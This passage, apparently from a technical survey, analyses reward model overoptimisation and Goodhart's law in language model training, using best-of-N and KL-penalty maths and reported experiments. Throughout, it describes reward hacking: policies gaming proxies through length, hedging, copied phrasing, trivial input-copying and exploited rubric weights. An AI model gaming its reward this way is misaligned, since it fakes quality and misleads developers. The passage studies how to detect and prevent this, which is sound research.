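Drawing more samples, training for longer or weakening the KL penalty normally raises the proxy score. True quality falls only if, among the highest-scoring outputs, those with higher scores are worse on average. Ordinary random error doesn't produce that pattern, but several other kinds of error do.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law, two of which require only selection for high scores. In *regressional Goodhart*, choosing the highest scores also means choosing errors that happen to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In *extremal Goodhart*, selection reaches cases where the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds, as when wind too strong for an instrument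 makes its readings too low. Of the other two, one involves someone intervening in the system and the other involves an agent with its own goals.

*Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range.

### Lucky errors alone

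Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent error,

$$
s=q+\varepsilon,
$$

where quality is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_q$, and the error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_\varepsilon$. The expected quality of an output with score $s$ is then

$$
\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\mu+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(s-\mu).
$$

If both standard deviations are 1, the fraction is one half, so half of every point above the average is luck. The table gives best-of-N results for this case, relative to the average output.

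| N | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Average quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The first tenfold increase in N adds 1.09 to quality and the last adds only 0.43, but quality never falls. The gains from a perfect scorer shrink in the same proportion, so diminishing returns alone aren't a sign that the scorer is bad. The score does become a more misleading measurement as N grows, overstating the winner's quality by 1.09 at N = 10 and by 2.72 at N = 10,000.

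Training with a KL penalty gives a similar result. The optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{s/\beta}=e^{q/\beta}\,e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. Because the error is independent of quality, its factor cancels when we calculate expected quality:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[q]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[q\,e^{q/\beta}]\;\mathbb{E}[e^{\varepsilon/\beta}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{q/\beta}]\;\mathbb{E}[e^{\varepsilon/\beta}]}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[q\,e^{q/\beta}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{q/\beta}]}.
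$$

So at a given $\beta$, training on the noisy score reaches the same average quality as training on true quality. The error only makes the policy move further to get there. For normal variables, quality rises by $\sigma_q^2/\beta$ and the KL divergence is $(\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

$$
\text{gain in quality}=\rho\,\sigma_q\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},
$$

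where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality. Plotted against the square root of the KL divergence, this is a straight line that never turns down. The cancellation does require $\mathbb{E}[e^{\varepsilon/\beta}]$ to be finite, which is not true of every error distribution.

### The 2022 measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that optimising a policy against a proxy reward model first raised and then lowered the policy's score from a reference reward model. The reference model had 6 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences, then optimised a GPT-3-type policy against each proxy.

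With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the change in the reference score, one for best-of-N and one for reinforcement learning:

$$
R_{\text{BoN}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).
$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between methods and proxies, and this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it also predicted results up to N = 60,000.

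The term $\alpha d$ is the straight line that lucky errors alone would give, and the $\beta$ term measures how fast the scorer's other errors eat into it. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

$$
d_{\text{BoN}}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad d_{\text{RL}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.
$$

Best-of-N loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance (four times the KL divergence), and reinforcement learning does so at $e$ times the peak distance (about 7.4 times the KL divergence). Reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how strongly two methods have optimised.

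"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" shows that independent normal errors in the proxy can't make quality fall. It attributes most of the decline in quality to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might always be better in the proxy's training data. The proxy then learns to reward length, and optimisation pushes answers past the point where extra length helps.

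Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so true quality held up better under optimisation. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher level and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings.

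There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons hold up about equally well under best-of-1,000 selection, whether that loss comes from their size or from the amount of training data. This supports using ordinary test results as a guide to robustness. However, the proxies shared an architecture and a source of labels, so they may have made similar kinds of error.

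*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Penalising length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't have been the only cause.

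### Outputs unlike the scorer's training data

A scorer's average error on the starting policy's outputs only loosely limits its error after optimisation. Best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely, so although scorer C misjudged only 1% of outputs, those outputs made up 47% of its choices at N = 64. In training with a KL penalty and scores between 0 and 1, the factor can reach $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

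These factors help explain why, as Fluri and colleagues proved, low error on test data doesn't guarantee low regret after optimisation. In practice, the loss of true quality depends on whether the scorer overrates rare outputs and whether optimisation finds them.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, looked for this effect in best-of-N. They sampled answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. When they chose among the answers with a public reward model, accuracy peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

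To detect atypical answers, Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to GSM8K problems. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike those it trained on, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward. With this penalty, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512.

This fits the idea that optimisation had been finding strange answers that the reward model overrated. But choosing the most typical answer, without using the reward, gave 80.3% at N = 512. Typical answers may be correct more often, so part of the improvement could come from using typicality as a second signal rather than from offsetting the reward model's errors.

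Gui and colleagues varied the input to a Tulu reward model that scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model received the problem and the answer, the accuracy of the highest-scoring of N answers peaked at N = 64. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points by N = 256. Hiding the problem while keeping the usual conversation format produced no clear decline, so the missing problem doesn't fully explain the fall, and the unfamiliar format probably contributed.

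Collecting new preferences as the policy changes keeps the reward model's training data closer to the outputs it has to score. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds of training each cover a distance $d/k$, with a new reward model each time, the total gain is

$$
k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).
$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d\log k$ but doesn't change the $\alpha$ term, so it doesn't reduce the harm from lucky errors. The estimate relies on the untested assumptions that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds.

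How far a policy can usefully move also depends on how much preference data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which the responses have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ responses, of which a fraction $p$ are possible answers to any given prompt. Comparisons give no information about any other response, so the best a policy can do is to pick the best of roughly $2pM$. Combining this with the limit set by the KL divergence gives

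$$
\text{gain in quality}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.
$$

Once the KL divergence reaches about $\log(pM)$, further optimisation can't add much and may do harm. More data raises this ceiling very slowly. When $M$ grows from 600 to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range, using a reference scorer with 70 billion parameters and a proxy with 0.6 billion. They recorded the peak average reference score that best-of-N reached for N up to 8,192. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, against 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt M$. A curve based on $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. Real reward models also generalise to responses they haven't seen, which the simple model represents only through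 $p$.

### Errors with heavy tails

Optimisation can also fail if the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the probability of very large gaps between the measure and the goal. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak when too much optimisation is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm.

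Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty protects against such errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Suppose the scorer's error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A policy could then raise the average score by at least 10 in any of these ways:

| Threshold for the error | Probability before | Probability after | KL divergence |
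|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 |

A higher threshold lets the policy achieve the same gain with a smaller KL divergence, because it needs the extreme outputs less often. The required divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, so a KL penalty of any strength can fail to prevent the gain. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would take a KL divergence of at least 50.

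In the second row, 99.99% of the outputs come from the same distribution as before, so average true quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of unlimited proxy reward and no real improvement *catastrophic Goodhart*. They prove that such policies exist, although not when the reward is bounded. Whether training would find one depends on how the training proceeds.

The penalty works when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality because, as explained earlier, the error's factor $\mathbb{E}[e^{\varepsilon/\beta}]$ cancels. When errors are heavy-tailed, this factor is infinite at every $\beta$, so it cannot cancel.

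Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores of the larger one, Starling-7B, looked approximately normal on 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring text found a sequence that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing that sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

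These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but they aren't conclusive. Kwa and colleagues measured scores rather than errors, and searched only a tiny part of the space of possible text. If the errors are light-tailed, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, perhaps because the features that wrongly raise a reward model's score also make an answer worse.

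### When wrong answers vary more than right ones

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows how this can happen with normal distributions. In the tasks it considers, each answer is either correct or incorrect, so best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one.

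Let the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of incorrect answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ normal scores is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. Only some of the samples are correct, but multiplying $n$ by a constant barely changes this expression when $n$ is large. Suppose that correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect ones the wider spread. The two maxima are about equal when

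$$
\mu_c+\sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n}=\mu_w+\sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n},
$$

which means that $\sqrt{2\log n}$ equals the gap in means divided by the gap in spreads. Call this ratio $z=(\mu_c-\mu_w)/(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)$. Squaring and solving for $n$ gives

$$
n^*=e^{z^2/2}.
$$

If correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, and incorrect answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1.5, then $z=2$ and $n^*=e^2$, or about 7. Beyond that point, an incorrect answer gets the top score more and more often, even though correct answers score higher on average.

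If half of the policy's answers are correct, numerical integration gives these success rates for best-of-N:

| N | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 50% | 61% | 65% | 64% | 61% | 50% | 21% |

The true peak is at N = 5, so $n^*$ is only a rough guide. Yano and colleagues likewise describe it as the point where the maxima cross, not as the exact optimum. Accuracy falls because answers with very high scores are less likely to be correct. An answer that scores 1.8 has a 69% chance of being correct, but the chance drops below 50% above a score of 3.5 and is only 12% at 5.

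Ranking accuracy predicts the start of this curve but not the end. If the policy is correct with probability $p$, and a correct answer outscores an incorrect one with probability $a$, then moving from one sample to two changes the success rate by

$$
p(1-p)(2a-1).
$$

So the second sample helps whenever $a$ is above one half, as in the example, where it is 71%. A scorer with the same means but a spread of about 1.27 for both groups would also have $a=71\%$, yet its success rate would approach 100% as N grows, while the first scorer's approaches zero. If correct answers instead have the lower mean but the wider spread, best-of-N gets worse at first and then improves.

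Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, covering mathematics and code. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. In their theory, this combination leads to a decline in quality, but it is not decisive evidence of one. Incorrect answers might vary more because some are obviously terrible and get very low scores, which does no harm. The decline depends on the upper tails, which can be similar even when the spreads differ if the scores aren't normally distributed.

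The analysis also leads to a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. The rule fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far and assumes that the one with the higher mean describes the correct answers. Sampling stops once the number of samples exceeds the estimated $n^*$, with a minimum of 32. With RAMO, a reward model for which best-of-N accuracy often declined as N grew, the rule improved accuracy in the cases where it declined and used fewer samples. Stopping early brought no gain where accuracy kept rising.

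### How the error distribution sets the limit

Gui and colleagues analyse what happens as N grows when quality is bounded and the error is independent of it. An extremely high score can come from an excellent output with a large error or from a poor output with a slightly larger one. The output is probably excellent if the larger error is much less likely, but if the two errors are almost equally likely, the score is weak evidence of quality.

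Suppose that correct answers have quality 1, incorrect ones have quality 0, and the error has density $f$. The odds that an answer with score $s$ is correct are

$$
\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{f(s-1)}{f(s)}.
$$

The table shows the resulting probabilities when 20% of answers are correct. It covers three error distributions: a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1 (whose density falls exponentially in both directions), and a heavy-tailed Student distribution with three degrees of freedom.

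| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 40% | 43% |
| 4 | 89% | 40% | 39% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 40% | 29% |
| 50 | about 100% | 40% | 21% |

If the scorer's errors are normally distributed, the true quality of the best-of-N output keeps rising towards the highest possible value as N grows. With Laplace errors, it levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, it peaks and then falls back to the average, so in the limit best-of-N is no worse than a random choice.

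A higher correlation between score and quality can postpone a decline in quality but doesn't change whether one eventually happens. Gui and colleagues ran simulations up to N = 512 and found a decline at all six correlations they tried for Student distributions with up to six degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, they found no decline, although the theory guarantees one at some larger N. Quality can therefore still decline at larger N even if it rises throughout a test.

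In the limit, optimising a scorer can do worse than choosing at random only if the scorer's errors depend on quality. If the error is normal but its standard deviation varies with quality, the highest scores eventually come from the quality level with the largest standard deviation, because at very high scores a wider spread matters more than a higher mean. Yano and colleagues' contest between correct and incorrect answers is the simplest case.

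True quality under best-of-N selection had clearly declined by N = 512 in four of six simulated settings where the scorer's noise was greatest on the worst outputs. In the setting with the largest decline, it fell well below that of random choice. One of the scorers that failed still had a ranking accuracy of 83%, so in principle a scorer can rank outputs fairly accurately and still lower true quality when optimised strongly.

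### How often real reward models fail

As mentioned earlier, Gui and colleagues found that outputs in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average in only six of 65 combinations of task and reward model, all in code generation. The measure behind that check is the *tail excess*,

$$
\frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1\bigl(Q(u)-\bar q\bigr)\,du,
$$

where $Q(u)$ is the curve from the best-of-N formula, $\bar q$ is the overall mean quality, and $\tau=0.875$ for the top eighth.

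Some of the six failing reward models lowered accuracy from N = 2 onwards. With InternLM2-7B, accuracy at N = 32 was 17 percentage points lower than for a single random answer, and with Nemotron-340B it was 8 points lower. Eurus-RM-7B showed the classic overoptimisation pattern, with a peak at N = 2 and a loss of 6 points by N = 32.

Gui and colleagues used the tail excess to decide whether to cap N. They split the prompts for each combination into two halves. If the excess was negative on one half, they chose the best N on that half as a cap and tested it on the other. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests in total. A cap clearly improved on N = 32 in nine of them, eight in code generation and one in science questions.

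They then asked which figures would have predicted those nine cases. Given one case where a cap helped and one where it didn't, the tail excess identified the first 98.3% of the time and ordinary ranking accuracy 97.2% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. The spread of the top scores, which a developer can measure without knowing the correct answers, did worse than guessing, at 35.5%. This is another reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from the distribution of scores alone.

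The reward models with bad upper tails were also bad at ranking in general, so a developer could have spotted them with a standard test. But the evidence is narrow, because eight of the nine cases came from one task and the data stop at N = 32. With so many cases from one task, almost any measure on which these reward models do badly at code would have predicted well.

Across all 65 combinations, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over always using N = 32. In the six combinations with a negative tail excess, they raised it by 9.2 points. A softer selection rule, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 points in those six, so the caps did not clearly improve on this simpler remedy. The tail measurement's advantage over ranking accuracy is that its underlying curve also indicates how many samples are too many.

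## Should a reward be built to tell the best outputs apart?

A developer who distrusts a scorer's highest scores can try to improve the scorer so that it separates excellent outputs from very good ones, or can give both the same score. Each approach has worked in some experiments. Which is better depends on whether score differences among the best outputs reflect differences in true quality.

### Adding distinctions at the top

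Zhang and colleagues, whose Theorem 1 implies that errors among the highest scores cost the most, built their rewards from *rubrics*. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight $w_i$. A language model checks the criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that the output meets:

$$
r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i},
$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Two good answers often meet the same criteria and tie. The rubric can't separate them until someone adds a criterion that only one of them meets.

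The refinement procedure starts with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt alone and a pool of answers from strong models. It then repeats these steps:

1. Score the whole pool with the current rubric and take the two highest-scoring answers.
2. Ask GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them.
3. Add that difference to the rubric, as a new criterion or a change to an old one.

In one medical example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The new criterion required the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did.

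The pool comes from stronger models because the policy rarely writes excellent answers itself. It takes 100 samples on average to get one answer in its own top 1%. But if most of the preferred answers come from a stronger model, an ordinary reward model may learn to recognise that model's phrasing and layout, and the policy can then earn reward by copying them. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 such answers to 5,000 of the policy's own, the reward model guided training no better. They note that other teams have succeeded with far more data, up to 20 million samples. A rubric is less exposed to this problem, since a criterion about urgent imaging doesn't depend on phrasing.

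Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rubrics at several stages of refinement. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse pool held 16 answers per prompt from several leading models. The win rates are how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

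| Training | General prompts | Health prompts | Finance prompts | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 0.172 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% | 0.300 |
| Initial rubrics | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
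| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

On general prompts, imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers worked better than reinforcement learning with the initial rubrics, and reinforcement learning with the best rubrics scored only about four points higher than imitation. This last gap was larger for health and much larger for finance.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that a mismatch between two models' preferences couldn't distort the comparison. The win rates are therefore weak evidence that anyone else would prefer the answers. The rise on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria curated by experts, is better evidence of real improvement.

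With 1,000 test prompts, a difference of less than about four points could be due to chance. The total gain from refinement is well above that, but the gain from diversity alone is not, although it has the same sign in every column.

In longer runs on health and finance, models trained with the initial rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained with rubrics refined on the diverse pairs also declined, but much later.

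### Do the new distinctions carry information?

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences. For pairs of answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 40.3% with the initial rubrics to 45.8% after refinement with one great pair and 49.2% after four. For pairs from the weaker base model, it rose only from 66.2% to 66.7% after one and 68.9% after four. So refinement helped more with the better answers, as intended.

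These agreement figures count ties as wrong, so they can fall below 50% without being worse than guessing. If a rubric ties on 30% of pairs, breaking those ties with a coin toss would add 15 points. The figures alone therefore can't show that the new criteria track quality, though the training results suggest they do.

*RuACT* (2026) measured separately how often rewards differed between answers and how well they agreed with independent judgments of quality. The method adds finer "child" criteria where existing ones no longer separate a model's answers. On 300 groups of eight answers, this raised the share of pairs with different rewards from 65.9% to 88.9%. Agreement with the quality judgments, counting tied rewards as half right, rose from 57.7% to 60.8%. Shuffling the new criteria separated even more pairs, 90.4%, but reduced agreement to 53.6%.

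By a rough calculation from these figures, accuracy on the pairs that each rubric separated was about 62% both before and after refinement, although the refined rubric separated many more pairs. With shuffled criteria, accuracy was 54%. The matched criteria therefore added information, while the shuffled ones added mostly noise and overturned some correct decisions.

### What a longer rubric can miss

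Comparing excellent answers doesn't protect against scorer C's flaw, which was giving bad answers high scores. In Zhang and colleagues' health rubrics, only 6.6% of the refinements introduced penalties or prohibitions, and these came more often from comparing good answers than from comparing great ones. Great answers contain few obvious mistakes, so comparing them rarely leads to a rule against such mistakes.

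Other rubrics have the same imbalance. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of these criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of criteria about avoiding something that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. The paper presents this as a correlation, not proof that the imbalance caused the errors.

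Comparing the policy's own answers during training can catch such mistakes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derives new criteria this way, because some errors appear only after the policy starts to exploit the original rubric.

A weighted average can also score an answer that misses a critical criterion above one that meets it. Suppose a rubric has one critical criterion with weight 3 and ten minor ones with weight 1. An answer that meets only the minor criteria scores 10/13, or 0.77, while one that meets the critical criterion and six minor ones scores 9/13, or 0.69. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that policies learn to exploit this. In its experiments, trained models' answers met more of the rubric's criteria but were less appropriate than the untrained model's, as judged on separate criteria from physicians. Changing how the criteria were combined,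 but not their wording, shifted this decline in medicine and dialogue.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed points with a statistical model from exam scoring that estimates quality from the whole pattern of passes and failures. The method beat standard GRPO by an average of 1.7 points over four test sets, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard criteria in medicine and science. So a developer may be able to tell strong answers apart better without writing new criteria.

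### Training a reward model on better answers

For a learned reward model, the obvious way to improve accuracy at the top is to collect more comparisons between excellent answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show why ordinary data teach so little there. Suppose each training pair consists of the best of $N$ answers and an independent random answer. Let $F(y)$ be the share of answers that $y$ beats. With unlimited data, the reward model learns the logarithm of how much more often an answer appears as the preferred one than as the rejected one. By the density for best-of-N, this is

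$$
r(y)=(N-1)\log F(y)+\text{constant}.
$$

With $N=4$, the learned reward differs by 4.8 between answers at the 10th percentile and the median, but by only 0.12 between answers at the 95th and 99th percentiles. A small estimation error can reverse the ranking of the second pair.

But in their experiments, adding more high-scoring answers to the pool lowered the reward model's accuracy on a safety dataset, school mathematics and general prompts. For safety, adding low-scoring answers helped most.

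Pukdee and colleagues explain this with what they call the between-mass principle: the learned gap between two answers grows when the pool contains more answers of intermediate quality. The safety test compared harmful answers with acceptable ones, so mediocre answers were the useful ones to add. The same principle supports adding excellent answers when the scorer has to tell excellent answers apart. These results therefore don't contradict Zhang and colleagues, but they suggest that improving accuracy among the best answers can reduce it elsewhere. Pukdee and colleagues measured only the reward models' accuracy and didn't train policies with them.

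### Giving rare high scores more weight

A developer can also leave the scores alone and change the training objective. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, do this for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that the policy's output scores above a threshold $\tau$. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, which equals $\int_0^1 p(\tau)\,d\tau$. Their method, TailRL, maximises

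$$
\int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\,d\tau .
$$

The derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so a threshold that the policy clears 1% of the time gets 100 times the weight of one that it always clears.

The objective also has a neat connection to best-of-N. Expanding the logarithm gives

$$
\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},
$$

and $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that all of $k$ samples miss the threshold. The gradient of TailRL is therefore the sum of the gradients for best-of-1, best-of-2, best-of-3 and so on, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

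In practice, the algorithm divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the outputs in a group that clear it, then subtracts the group's average. Take a group of eight with three poor outputs, four fair ones and one excellent one:

| Output | Reward | Number | Weight in ordinary training | Weight in TailRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 3 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 | −0.025 |
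| Excellent | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.475 |

Ordinary training reinforces the fair outputs, while TailRL slightly discourages them. This has much the same effect as the "beneficial error" of marking down a mediocre output, but without making the scorer less accurate.

In one task, Qwen3-1.7B rewrote slow C++ programs. A rewrite earned a reward of zero if it failed a test, and a reward equal to its speedup otherwise. At the start, 74% of rewrites were wrong, 24% were correct but no faster, and 2% were correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO taught the model to copy the input, which is safe and earns a reward of 1. TailRL kept the model trying riskier rewrites, so more of them failed, but the average reward reached 2.92. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 samples was on average 7.7 times as fast as the input, compared with 0.98 times with GRPO.

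In a maze task, TailRL learned even when the starting policy found a shortest path as rarely as once in 10,000 attempts, while GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably under those conditions. When the starting policy succeeded more often, the methods performed similarly.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues computed all these rewards directly, from measurements such as run times and path lengths. An ordinary reward model is learned, and it might be wrong about the single "excellent" output in the group of eight. TailRL would then put all its positive weight on the misjudged output, whereas ordinary training would give almost half of its positive weight to the four fair outputs. The results are therefore a good argument for emphasising the best outputs when the reward is a reliable measurement, but they don't show that this works with an ordinary reward model.

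### Merging scores that differ only by noise

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward models already make too many distinctions. In one example, the task is to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct, since Farah won the men's doubles, but the reward model Skywork V1 gives them −1.3 and −19.3. Jack Sock, who didn't win, gets −18.8.

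They measure two properties separately. *Discriminative ability* is the share of pairs of unequal quality that a scorer orders correctly. *Specificity* is the share of pairs of equal quality that it scores as equal, within some tolerance. On a set of prompts with several correct answers, Skywork V1 reached 99.2% discriminative ability but only 42.4% specificity, even though the tolerance was a tenth of the spread of scores for each prompt.

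A scorer can correctly order every pair of answers that differ in quality and still have this problem. Suppose quality comes in whole steps and the scorer's error is always less than half a step. A worse answer then never outscores a better one, but answers of equal quality almost never get exactly the same score. The policy can learn whatever feature causes the difference in scores.

Their remedy groups answers whose scores are too close to separate reliably:

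1. Score each answer four times while randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's units, a technique called dropout, to estimate how uncertain the score is.
2. Calculate the probability that the true scores of each pair differ by less than a set amount.
3. Form clusters in which every pair is probably equal, and replace the scores with whole numbers that follow the order of the clusters.

This made GRPO training about 15% slower. For Skywork V1, it raised specificity to 52.5% and lowered discriminative ability only to 97.4%. For GRM, another reward model, it raised specificity from 41.4% to 78.5% but lowered discriminative ability from 97.0% to 82.6%.

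Viswanathan and colleagues tested how this affects training by building a reward model with a known flaw. Most of its training pairs rewarded following instructions, but 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores first improved, then hedged more and more while following instructions less well. A policy trained on clustered scores hedged much less and kept its ability to follow instructions.

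They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four public reward models at two strengths of KL penalty, and evaluated it on three test sets. Clustering gave better results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and made no clear difference in the other 14.

This record looks slightly better than it is. In one of the 14, accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of three clustered runs failed, and the comparison counted as level only because the runs varied so much. Some of the gains are also just smaller declines from the starting model. With GRM and a weak KL penalty, MATH accuracy started at 47.2% and fell to 39.5% with raw scores and 45.9% with clustered ones.

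Dropout can only reveal errors that change when parts of the network are missing. If a reward model consistently gives long answers much higher scores, clustering will still separate them from short ones. Viswanathan and colleagues also acknowledge that merging scores may slow learning, as one would expect because it reduces reward variance.

### Flattening the highest scores

A gentler approach keeps the order of all the scores but shrinks the gaps near the top. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the reward $r$ with

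$$
u(x,y)=\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.
$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a good reference answer, usually one at the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers. Most reward models learn from comparisons in a way that makes $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ the probability that people prefer the answer to the reference. As $r$ increases, $u$ rises almost as fast as $r$ below the reference and soon levels off above it.

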